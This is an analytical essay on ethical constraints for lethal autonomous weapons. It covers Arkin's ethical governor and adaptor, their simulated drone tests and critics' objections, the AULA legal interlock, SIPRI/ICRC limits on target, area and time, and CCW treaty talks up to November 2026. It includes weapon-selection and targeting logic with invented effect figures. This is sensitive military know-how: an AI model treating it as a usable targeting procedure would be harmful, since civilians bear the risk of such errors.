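Arkin's claim that machines could behave better than soldiers depends on a way to make the machines obey the law. With funding from the US Army Research Office, Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed one and built a prototype in simulation. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes software that sits between the program that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Whenever the program selects a lethal action, the governor checks it against coded rules and either allows or blocks it.

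The ethical governor is named after the device James Watt added to the steam engine to keep it running within safe bounds. It can block an attack but never proposes one, much as Watt's device regulated the engine without supplying power. Engineers can add it to a robot whose other software contains no legal rules, and a lawyer can read its rules without understanding the rest of the robot.

### The formal aim

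Let ρ be the response that the robot's control program proposes in a given situation, and let U be the set of lethal responses that would be unethical, which in practice means contrary to the coded rules. The governor must guarantee that no response in U ever reaches the weapons. It does so with a simple mapping:

- if ρ is not in U, the robot carries out ρ;
- if ρ is in U, the governor replaces it with ø, the null response, and the robot does not fire.

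*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes a later version in which the governor can also substitute a different, acceptable response. In both versions, the governor informs the operator and the robot's planning software which rule blocked the attack, so that they can change the plan.

A robot that never fired would satisfy this aim. The aim is also only as good as the definition of U, which depends on the rules people have written and what the robot's sensors have detected.

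### How the governor stores a rule

Each rule is a short record. The prototype's rule protecting cultural sites looks like this, with the full description slightly shortened:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
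| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The descriptions are for human readers. When the robot proposes an attack, the governor evaluates only the logical forms of rules marked as active. "Discriminated" means the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.

The description above protects a building, but the logical form forbids an attack on any identified target near one. A programmer also has to decide what distance counts as "near". Even a simple rule therefore requires legal choices that the written law leaves open.

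The governor keeps rules from the laws of war in long-term memory, since they apply to every mission and rarely change. Changing them requires special two-key authorisation. The governor keeps the rules of engagement for a particular mission, such as the boundaries of the area where the robot may attack, in short-term memory. Prohibitions can come from either set of rules, but obligations, which are instructions to attack a certain kind of target, come only from the rules of engagement.

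### From sensor data to permission

The robot's perception software assigns each object it detects a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty score. Before the mission, people set the minimum certainty for each class. The governor combines these results with maps, mission limits and outside intelligence to produce plain statements, for example that the target is inside a permitted "kill zone" or close to a medical facility. It produces a new set every time the control program proposes an action.

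A logic program then compares the statements with the rules. It does this only if the robot has authority to use lethal force, there is a military need, and somebody has accepted responsibility for the mission. The checks run in a fixed order:

1. *Identification.* If the certainty is below the minimum, the robot does not fire. It may move or look again to gather better evidence.
2. *Prohibitions.* If even one prohibition applies, the robot does not fire. If a target it had already identified has surrendered or been wounded, the governor reclassifies that person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
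3. *Obligations.* If no order requires an attack on this target, the robot does not fire, even if firing would be lawful.
4. *Proportionality.* The governor searches for a weapon and a release point that would keep civilian harm within the limit for this target. If it finds none, the robot does not fire.

The third check is stricter than the law, which does not require soldiers to have orders for every shot. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, want lethal force to be obligatory, not merely permitted, partly because this makes it easier to trace responsibility to the people who wrote the order. The drawback is that a robot that passes all four checks cannot decide that a particular killing is pointless, as a soldier with permission to fire can. Any mercy beyond the rules has to come from an operator who intervenes.

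### The search for the least harm

The proportionality check starts with the weapon most effective against the target. It tries every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target and rejects any that would break a prohibition, for instance by damaging a hospital. For each remaining point, it estimates the "carnage", meaning damage to buildings and casualties of every kind, and keeps the point with the lowest estimate. If that harm is too great for a target of that importance, the governor moves to a less effective weapon and repeats the search.

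Arkin and colleagues invented figures for each weapon so that they could run the simulation. These are the ones for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Effectiveness | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
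| GBU-12 guided bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

A second table, also hypothetical, sets how much harm the governor will accept. Each target has a military necessity from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
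| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The published procedure stops at the first weapon that brings the harm within the limit. It finds the least harmful release point for that weapon but doesn't check whether a smaller weapon would harm fewer people. Programmers could easily make it compare every weapon, but they would then have to decide how much effectiveness to give up to spare a civilian. The prototype doesn't require that decision because it puts effectiveness first.

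### Two simulated attacks

The researchers tested the governor in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. A simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flew along a set path through two kill zones, with authority to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. The researchers set its control program to attack every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could restrain it. No important targets were known to be in the area, and the military necessity value was 2.

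In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside the first kill zone. The control program orders an attack. The governor produces four relevant statements: the target is in the kill zone, the drone has identified it, it is a group of soldiers, and it is near a cultural landmark. The identification and the landmark together trigger the cultural prohibition. The governor blocks the attack and reports the reason, so the search for a weapon does not begin.

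The researchers based this scenario on an Associated Press report from September 2006 that the American military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The officers had to decide whether to attack, while the simulated drone applied a rule about landmarks to a label on a map, both supplied in advance. The simulation is good evidence that the rule, the map and the weapon control work together, but a funeral held by the same soldiers in an unmarked field would not have triggered the rule.

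In the other, harder scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy in the second kill zone, with a hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. Attacking the convoy breaks no prohibition, and an order that "enemy convoys must be engaged" creates an obligation, so the governor searches for a release point.

It rejects points from which a GBU-12 would damage the hospital, because the law of war forbids that. It also rejects points from which the bomb would damage the apartment building, because the convoy isn't important enough to justify so many deaths. Eventually it finds a point that leaves both buildings undamaged but may kill the people in the taxi. At this level of necessity the table permits low collateral damage, so the drone may fire.

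A careful commander might have rejected this result. By the researchers' figures, a Hellfire would have spared anyone more than 20 feet from the impact. One missile had a 20% chance of success, but if each shot was independent, firing all four had a chance of 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The governor did not evaluate this option because the bomb had already passed its checks. Its search also covers only weapons, aim and release points, whereas a commander could have waited for the convoy to leave the built-up area or warned the people in the taxi.

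### Building restraint into ordinary behaviour

The governor is one of four parts in Arkin's larger design. An abstract on FoAM's *robot ethics* page lists the others. The first, *ethical behaviour control*, would build ethical constraints into the robot's behaviour from the outset. This would stop the control program from proposing most unlawful attacks, and the governor would block the rest. The simulations left this part out so that the governor would have attacks to block. In a real robot, the two parts would offer less protection than they appear to if both relied on the same faulty map or mistaken identification.

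### Disabling weapons after mistakes

The *ethical adaptor* acts after an attack has gone wrong. The robot estimates the actual harm using its own sensors and reports from people on the ground, and compares it with the harm the governor predicted. If the actual harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds points to a running total that Arkin and colleagues call "guilt". Each class of weapon has its own threshold, lowest for the most destructive. When the total passes a threshold, the robot can no longer use that class of weapon for the rest of the mission. When the total reaches its maximum, the robot loses the use of all its weapons and can only do work such as reconnaissance. The total cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides it.

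In the researchers' example, a drone predicts that bombing an enemy unit will harm no civilians. Ground forces then find that the bomb killed two, and the drone detects serious damage to a civilian building. The adaptor gives 1 point for each civilian death, 50 for the underestimate of civilian casualties and 25 for the underestimate of damage to buildings. Because the mission is of medium importance, it multiplies the sum by 0.75:

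0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

This is enough to disable the drone's bombs. The drone attacks its next target with a Hellfire missile, again kills more civilians than predicted, and reaches the maximum of 100, which disables everything.

The researchers chose these weights arbitrarily, but the example shows that the adaptor is mainly a check on the governor's predictions. Only 1.5 of the 57.75 points come from the deaths themselves. A death that the governor had predicted and permitted would add at most 0.75 points, so it would take at least 134 such deaths to disarm the drone, while a single friendly casualty would disarm it immediately. Checking predictions is useful, since a robot that has just mispredicted the effects of a large bomb should not drop another. But the multiplier falls to 0.5 for the most important missions, so the adaptor penalizes errors least when the governor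 also permits the most harm.

Sharkey objects to calling this guilt. The software switches off weapons when the total reaches a threshold, much as a thermostat switches off the heating, and a neutral name such as "weapons disabler" would describe it better. Sharkey worries that lawmakers who hear about a robot with guilt and compassion will overestimate what it can do. Arkin and colleagues state in a footnote that the robot feels nothing, but they still argue that a robot exhibits compassion if it strictly follows the laws of war. Sharkey answers that never having stopped children from taking food doesn't make a refrigerator compassionate. The objection is fair, but it concerns how the cutoff is described, not whether it is worth having.

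### Recording who accepted responsibility

Arkin's design tries to close the responsibility gap that Sparrow describes by making people accept responsibility before a mission. The *responsibility advisor*, which the researchers had partly built by 2009, takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, military identity number and date of last training, which the system verifies.
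2. The operator chooses from missions that a commander has already approved.
3. The system presents each obligation to use lethal force in plain language, with related past cases, and the operator accepts them one at a time.
4. It does the same for any prohibition that has changed since the operator's training.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

Arkin and colleagues also assign responsibility to whoever writes the rules of engagement and whoever translates them into code. They do not allow the rules to change during a mission, and they advise against opaque machine learning in the ethical components, so that investigators can later see exactly which rules the robot was following, though they accept that this will not settle every case.

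This is a reasonable answer to Sparrow when a rule was wrong or an operator ignored one, but a weaker answer when the perception software made the mistake. That software is outside the ethical components and may well have learned from data, so an operator could understand and accept every rule and still be unable to predict what the robot will mistake for a tank.

There is also little evidence that the advisor improves decisions. In the 2009 test, an experimenter played an untrained user and confirmed that the right warnings appeared for two missions. One was the cemetery mission, and the other came from a video in which a helicopter crew shoots three men planting a bomb and is then told to kill the one who is wounded. Later experiments would have to test whether the warnings lead operators to follow the law more closely. People who have to click through screens before every mission may stop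 reading them.

### Overriding the governor

Operators can override the governor in either direction. One person can stop an attack without giving a reason, but two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must agree to permit an attack the governor has blocked. The system first lists each rule they are about to break and requires them to acknowledge it. It then sends a record to military lawyers and international authorities.

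Arkin and colleagues include this option because the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that leaders facing an imminent catastrophe may have to break the laws of war and bear the guilt. But they don't recommend using it, and suggest that designers might be wise to omit it. They say the system could then make mistakes only by failing to fire, but a governor working from false information can also permit an unlawful attack.

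The published logic has a further weakness. It combines the governor's decision and the operator's override using an "exclusive or", so the override always reverses the governor's decision. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it to stop the robot firing. If the target then drives up to a hospital, the governor withdraws its permission, and an override that is still on now permits the attack. Engineers could prevent this by using separate commands for stopping and permitting an attack, with the stop command always taking priority. The published procedures for the two cases differ, which suggests that the designers would want this result, but the logic table does not ensure it.

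### Dependence on perception

All of these safeguards depend on the robot identifying targets accurately. Arkin and colleagues call accurate identification "a major assumption" of their research, and in 2012 they conceded that it was beyond the state of the art in most situations. Sharkey calls the governor a "back-end system" because it cannot itself tell a grandmother in a wheelchair from a tank and relies entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet built.

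Sharkey goes slightly too far in adding that the governor has no inference engine, since the prototype included a logic interpreter. But the interpreter only combines the statements it receives. If the perception software reports a tank, the interpreter has no general knowledge it could use to detect that the "tank" is parked among swings and slides.

Sparrow points out that the robot must distinguish a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, from many angles and in poor light. It must also find and count the unarmed people nearby, including children, because any estimate of civilian harm depends on that count. The robot may miss someone inside a building or under a tree, and the governor will then choose a release point as though that person were not there.

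Requiring a minimum certainty reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. If the minimum is 95% and the certainty figure is accurate, the robot will have misidentified about five in every hundred targets that only just pass. The governor cannot identify those five. The certainty figure may also be wrong in unfamiliar surroundings.

Some gaps in the governor's information also block an attack, but others do not. Weak evidence that an object is a tank blocks an attack, but a prohibition takes effect only if the governor has a statement that triggers it. If a school has become a hospital since the map was drawn, and the sensors do not recognise it, the governor has no statement that a hospital is nearby and the prohibition does not apply. The prototype's logic has values for true and false but none for "unknown". Designers could instead require positive evidence that an area contains no hospital,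 which would be safer but would block many more attacks.

Arkin expects machines eventually to identify targets better than people do, because they can process data faster, carry more kinds of sensors and receive information from many vantage points at once. But more sensors will not help when the lawfulness of an attack depends on something that is not visible, so the governor is most credible where an object's appearance and location almost settle whether it is a lawful target.

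### Judgements that resist coding

Even if the robot's perception were perfect, somebody would still have to put the law into a form that a computer can apply. Fleischman (2015), in *Just say “no!” to lethal autonomous robotic weapons*, quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who calls the laws of armed conflict and rules of engagement "a hodge-podge" that is open to interpretation throughout. In Asaro's view, they seldom dictate a particular action and mainly serve to make people think about what they are doing.

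Arkin replies that the robot only has to apply rules that people have already agreed on, not work out what is right. He told Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep" because the rules are so explicit in many cases. Some rules are that explicit, such as a boundary on a map or an order to attack only on certain dates.

Other rules seem explicit but have exceptions that are hard to code. The prototype's rules forbid attacking civilian hospitals in any circumstances. Under Article 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, however, a hospital can lose its protection if people use it for acts harmful to the enemy and persist after a warning. To code that exception, a programmer would need software that recognises a harmful act, gives a suitable warning and determines how long people need to respond. Leaving the exception out is much easier, and it errs towards protecting the hospital. A governor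 can often avoid a difficult legal judgement by being stricter than the law.

Proportionality has no equally simple solution. According to Sparrow, how many civilian deaths an attack could justify depends on the advantage it would bring, the other ways of hitting the target or achieving the same aim, the available weapons, and the consequences of waiting, including the chance of another opportunity. The governor represents most of this as a number from 1 to 5. Somebody has to update that number whenever the target's value changes.

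The table of permitted harm also leaves people to solve what Sharkey calls the hard problem of proportionality. In the convoy simulation, the governor calculated where to release the bomb, but the conclusion that destroying the convoy was worth the lives of the people in the taxi followed from two human decisions. People had given the convoy a 2 and accepted low collateral damage for any target with that number, without considering this taxi. A commander could set the limit at no civilian harm for every target. That rule would be easy to code but would forbid many lawful attacks.

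When rules conflict, the governor always lets a prohibition override an obligation. Sharkey's remaining complaint, that it has no way to resolve such conflicts in a new situation, is therefore not strictly true. The method works well when the only question is whether to fire, but it gives no guidance when people would also die if the weapon held fire, for example when an enemy is shooting at refugees from beside a mosque.

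Fleischman takes the point about new situations further, arguing that combat changes too quickly for any closed set of rules to describe it. Fleischman cites Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who conclude that a complete moral program would need "a God's eye view" of every relevant fact. Fleischman also cites a thought experiment by Englert and colleagues, an artificial case in which a robot has two options, one clearly better than the other, but can find the better one only by solving the halting problem. Solving it would mean determining, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, and computer scientists have proved that no program can do this.

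These arguments refute the idea of a machine that always finds the right action, but they are weaker against the governor, which can refuse to fire when it cannot reach an answer in time. The prototype's rules combine a limited number of true-or-false statements, so a computer can always evaluate them. The practical danger lies in cases the rules omit, where the governor quickly reaches a wrong answer.

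### Verification

The short, readable rules are easier to test. If they use 20 true-or-false statements, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or 1,048,576, and a computer can check every one to confirm that the rules never permit an attack that a coded prohibition forbids. Engineers cannot check a large learned system nearly as thoroughly. However, this test covers only the logic, not whether the statements match the world or whether the list of prohibitions is complete.

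Fleischman doubts that anyone could test the rest properly. Supporters of autonomous weapons recommend testing each system to learn its limits, but do not explain where engineers would find wartime conditions for the tests. Fleischman also cites a software error that contributed to the destruction of the Iranian airliner in 1988. The American ships' tracking system gave the airliner a label that it had used less than an hour earlier for a fighter jet coming in to land, so the crew could misread the airliner's course as an attack. A governor that received the same mistaken label would have applied its rules correctly but treated the airliner as a fighter jet.

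Arkin cannot answer this criticism with his simulations, because the researchers supplied the maps, the weapon figures and the correct identifications. Arkin and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and do not claim that their rules cover everything a battlefield would require. It is also unclear whether the American military ever planned to use the design. Arkin told Hyman, a science and technology writer, that researchers finish such a project, hand it in, and "get little or no feedback".

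Fleischman's final objection is moral, calling the governor an "ethical smoke-screen" that makes research on killing machines respectable and urging engineers to refuse to work on it. The risk is real if officials treat a working simulation as proof that a weapon can obey the law. But if a government has already decided to use an autonomous weapon, software that keeps it out of a marked hospital zone could still save lives, provided that nobody relies on the software to justify sending the weapon into places where it would otherwise not be sent.

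### The legal interlock

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) keeps a separate software check but gives it less to decide. It proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a general scheme for AI systems that act on behalf of companies, governments or armed forces. A register links each system to a legally responsible person or organisation. The system's authority comes from documents that pair ordinary legal text with rules a computer can apply. For a weapon, these documents would include the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the plan for each mission.

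Software called a *legal interlock* compares every proposed action with these documents before it happens. The interlock can allow the action, deny it, forward it to a central control system, or refer it to a named person. It denies any attack outside the mission plan. The commander and the legal officer make the judgements of distinction and proportionality, which other software may inform but not make. For chosen types of attack, the plan can require the commander and the legal officer to approve separately, each through their own interlock, so that one compromised component cannot authorise force alone.

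The interlock therefore does not need a table that sets permitted deaths against military necessity. It still depends on perception, because a plan that permits attacks on tanks is only as reliable as the software that recognises them. AULA can reject sensor data that fails a test of its origin or integrity, but an authentic image of a bulldozer would pass that test, and the recognition software could still classify it as a tank. Blycha and colleagues also accept that poor drafting can do harm and that the interlock restricts only what the clauses mention.

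For operations without communications, the control system loads some clauses of the mission plan onto dedicated hardware in the weapon before launch. These clauses fix the area, the period and the types of target. The hardware enforces them without a link, so the weapon's authority ends at the preset limits even if nobody can reach it. When contact returns, the weapon sends back a record of its decisions, and the control system checks it against the remaining clauses, too late to prevent any attack they would have forbidden.

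Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. The drone carries four clauses, the control system holds two more, and the drone refuses any manoeuvre that its onboard clauses forbid. It is unarmed, and they leave the detailed application to lethal weapons for a later paper. They have not yet published a formal specification, an analysis of how an enemy might attack the system, or measured results. An enemy who jams the link may also interfere with satellite navigation, and the weapon could then misjudge whether it is still inside its permitted area.

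A recall takes effect only when the weapon receives it. If a commander allows one hour for a mission and the link fails after ten minutes, the weapon may not receive a recall during the remaining fifty. An attack that needs two new approvals would have to wait for the link to return, but one that the onboard clauses already permit could go ahead, even if the commander had since learned that civilians were in the area.

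## Limits on targets, place and time, and the effort to make them law

Blycha and colleagues would load clauses onto a weapon before launch that limit it to an area, a period and a list of target types. Armed forces used such limits long before anyone proposed a legal interlock. Their main advantage over coded law is that most of them work without any judgement by the weapon. A timer ends a mission after an hour whether or not the software has correctly interpreted what its sensors detected. People still have to make the difficult judgements, but they make them before launch, about a particular place and a short period.

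The most influential catalogue of these limits came from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, which held a two-day workshop for experts in June 2019. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, start from the fact that something in the environment triggers an autonomous weapon. The person who activates it therefore doesn't know exactly what it will strike, when or where. They propose three kinds of control to compensate:

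- *Controls on the weapon's use* restrict its task, the types of target, the duration, the area and the effects, and provide a way to deactivate it or make it fail safely.
- *Controls on the environment* confine the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out while it operates.
- *Controls through human–machine interaction* let a person supervise the weapon and intervene.

Boulanin and colleagues expect most uses to need a combination of these measures. Under their legal test, the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the effects of an attack and be able to limit them as the law requires. They also point out that the measures are not tied to a particular technology, so a rule based on them would not become obsolete when recognition software improves.

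### What each limit adds

**Target type.** Under the 1977 Protocol, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature, but a bus becomes a lawful target only while it serves a military function, such as carrying troops. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that has carried soldiers but returned to purely civilian service before the weapon strikes. Restricting weapons to objectives that are military by nature removes most errors of this kind, because a tank's status seldom changes quickly. This limit depends on machine perception more than the others do, since the weapon still has to recognise the tank, and it does not protect people standing nearby.

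If a weapon is limited to a small area, a commander can check that area for homes, schools and roads before an attack. The weapon also needs a time limit, because the results go out of date as people and vehicles move. It can enforce the time limit with an ordinary clock, but to stay within the area it must track its own position, and an enemy may interfere with that.

A cap on the number of attacks forces a pause in which somebody may discover a targeting error, though it doesn't make the first error less likely. Suppose that recognition software chooses a wrong target in 5% of attacks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong target in twenty attacks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In practice the errors may not be independent, because software that mistakes one model of farm vehicle for a rocket launcher is likely to repeat the mistake wherever it finds that model.

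Restricting a system to areas without civilians can be the strongest limit, since a misidentified object there is much less likely to have civilians in or near it. This condition is easiest to meet under water or far out at sea. On land, a force may order residents to leave, but some will not hear the order or will be unable to go, and those who stay keep their legal protection.

**Self-deactivation.** The CCW's 1996 amended protocol on mines contains a limit of this kind for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. Of 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could therefore remain live after 30 days and 10 after 120 days. The protocol is a useful precedent because states agreed on specific numbers, including permitted failure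 rates. However, a weapon that searches for targets could do a good deal of damage in 30 days.

### A radar-seeking munition

A munition like the Harpy shows why area and time matter. Suppose intelligence staff have found one enemy radar and checked that no civilians are near it. The commander sends a munition to search a square around the radar and attack one radar emitting the right type of signal. Other radars in the square may match, such as one the enemy had switched off during the survey or one on the roof of a school. The staff have not checked for civilians near any of these.

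The following figures are invented. At launch there is on average one unknown matching radar per 1,000 square kilometres, and in each hour of flight another 0.5 per 1,000 square kilometres arrive or start transmitting. For an area of *A* square kilometres and a flight of *t* hours, the expected number of unknown radars is

m = A × (1 + 0.5t) / 1,000.

If there are *k* unknown radars and the munition is equally likely to strike any radar that transmits during its flight, the chance that it strikes the known one is 1/(*k* + 1). If the unknown radars are scattered at random, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution with mean *m*, the average chance over all values of *k* is (1 − e⁻ᵐ)/*m*.

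| Search area | Flight time | Expected unknown radars | Chance of striking the radar the staff checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km × 10 km | 30 minutes | 0.125 | 94% |
| 10 km × 10 km | 6 hours | 0.4 | 82% |
| 30 km × 30 km | 30 minutes | 1.125 | 60% |
| 30 km × 30 km | 6 hours | 3.6 | 27% |

The munition, sensor and software are the same in every row. Tripling each side of the square multiplies its area by nine, so the larger square worsens the forecast more than the longer flight does. The two changes also compound, because new radars can appear anywhere in the larger square throughout the six hours.

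The forecast is worse if the crew of the known radar switch it off, because the munition can then strike only a radar that nobody has checked. In this model, the chance that at least one unchecked radar is available is 1 − e⁻ᵐ, which is 12% in the first row and 97% in the last. The model also omits changes around the known radar, where a road that was empty at four in the morning may be full of traffic by ten.

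A serious military objection to keeping the search area small is that air-defence crews move their radars to avoid attack, and a commander may buy a loitering munition precisely to find the ones that intelligence staff have missed. Most of these radars may well be lawful targets, but a commander who does not know where they are cannot weigh the harm that an explosion there would do to civilians. The commander could survey a larger area before launch, or use the munition over empty country or open sea, where a large search area adds little risk. No single limit in square kilometres would therefore suit every attack.

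### The two-tier proposal

In 2021 the ICRC turned this reasoning into a legal position, asking states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, to prohibit those that target people, and to restrict all others. The restrictions closely follow the scheme it had published with SIPRI. They would limit targets, duration, area and scale, allow use only where civilians are absent, and require human supervision with the ability to step in. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the ICRC and the United Nations called for the same two prohibitions again in August.

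Diplomats call this structure the two-tier approach. At the experts' session of 3 September, Switzerland described it as clear prohibitions of some systems and effective regulation of others, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The ban on unpredictable weapons depends partly on how people use them, so a lawyer could not sort all weapons into two lists by design alone. According to Jurist, the ban covers weapons that are unpredictable by design or in a particular use. The munition in the example might be lawful in the smallest square and unlawful in the largest.

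The ban on targeting people is simpler to apply, but armed forces find it harder to accept. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons that target people would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at significant risk. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort, and a weapon that fires when a person matches a profile can hardly meet that standard.

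The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons whose target profile "represents one or more persons", so a weapon could attack a vehicle with soldiers inside but not the infantry walking beside it. This distinction will seem arbitrary to someone who objects to any machine choosing which humans die. It is easier to defend as a way of reducing mistakes, because a tank's shape is good evidence that it is military, while a human shape is poor evidence that someone is a combatant and no evidence that the person is still fighting.

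### What the experts' draft contains

The CCW expert group worked from a draft by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, who revised it from 2024 until September 2026. The version of December 2025 follows the two-tier structure but omits the ban on weapons that target people. In the first tier, the GGE on LAWS text prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that

- are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or otherwise cannot comply with the law;
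- have effects in an attack that users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

It also prohibits using any autonomous weapon to attack civilians or civilian objects.

The second tier applies to autonomous weapons in general and requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase whose meaning governments dispute. The draft lists measures states should take to meet this requirement. Besides the limits on the scale of an operation, these include keeping the weapon within a defined perimeter and using it only against "military objects". They also include legal reviews, realistic testing, training, and investigations of incidents that may have broken the law.

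The draft's prohibitions use mandatory language, but they mostly restate the existing laws of war. Its limits on duration, area and number of attacks would add more detail than those laws contain, but the draft uses only "should" for them and sets no maximums. A government could comply while letting a weapon operate across an area the size of a province, provided that it could still anticipate and limit the effects.

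By July 2026, later versions had dropped some provisions, including the restriction on targets. The ICRC asked the group to restore it by limiting targets to "military objectives by nature", and cites the December clause as an earlier version of the same rule. The December term, "military objects", was less exact, but read literally it would also have excluded people as targets.

In den Bosch removed another provision on 3 September. As worded in December, it provided that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, apart from small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. In den Bosch told the United Nations meeting that some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, and that "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Deleting the paragraph avoided both problems but left the text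 with fewer provisions covering weapons before they are used.

The group adopted its report the next day. At a United Nations preparatory meeting the following week, France said the report lacked legal reviews of modified systems, technical requirements for tests, the practical side of accountability, and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. Panama regretted the loss of some guidance on how to apply human control in practice. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

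France's point about mission parameters affects all the other limits. In the radar example, a commander who sets a ten-kilometre square can make a fairly good forecast. If the munition's software is allowed to enlarge the square when it finds nothing, that forecast no longer applies. The experts' draft dealt with this in December, and a future instrument would need to as well.

The agreed definition creates a different problem for limits on area. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) notes that earlier drafts required a weapon and its components to be functionally integrated, whereas the adopted text refers to components "operating together". In den Bosch told delegates that the meaning was essentially the same. The article questions this, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, a distant computer may confirm it and any of several weapons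 may attack it, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. A perimeter is easy to draw for one munition, but for such a network drafters would have to decide whether it applies to the sensors, the weapons or the places where attacks may land. The last is probably the most useful for protecting civilians.

### The conference of November 2026

The agreed report did not oblige anyone to negotiate a treaty. The decision on whether to negotiate one belonged to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. All 128 parties could take part, and the conference acts by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

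In September 2025, Brazil told the expert group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026, more than 70 states had taken this view, 66 of them parties to the CCW, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed a mandate with a deadline. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that they wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. A protocol is a binding agreement attached to the CCW. There are five, on subjects such as blinding lasers. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable,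 with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end of that period.

Six days later, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports five votes against and nine abstentions. The five were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The resolution called for "an instrument", which need not be binding, so the vote was a weaker commitment than it appears. At the conference itself, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist.

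The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and finished before dawn on Saturday the 21st. Løvold (2026), whose newsletter openly favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the wording changed over the last two days. On Thursday evening the text still included "negotiate" and "protocol", but with "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives. On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

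At about two in the morning, the proposal was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the description of what the instrument would contain. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The final decision gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. Jurist reports that states will not decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished and the group has made a recommendation.

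*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement from the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, and a news report on campaigners' reactions. The ministry called the result a significant step forward, while the campaigners were disappointed. The change in mandate gives the Swiss view some support, since in 2023 states had asked the experts only for "elements of an instrument" and now they have asked for the instrument itself. However, the parties have not promised that it will contain any prohibitions, and any of them can still prevent it from becoming law.

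### Why the governments disagree

Russia accepts that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and sees no convincing case for adding preventive restrictions. It told the United Nations meeting in September that such weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Russia nevertheless wants the talks to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto.

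Existing law already forbids the attack in the last row of the radar example if the commander cannot limit its effects. But the law has no procedure for deciding whether a square is too large, and two armies could reach very different answers in good faith. More detailed rules would narrow the difference. The experts' draft also allows some of the national discretion Russia prefers, because it lets each state choose its own hours and distances.

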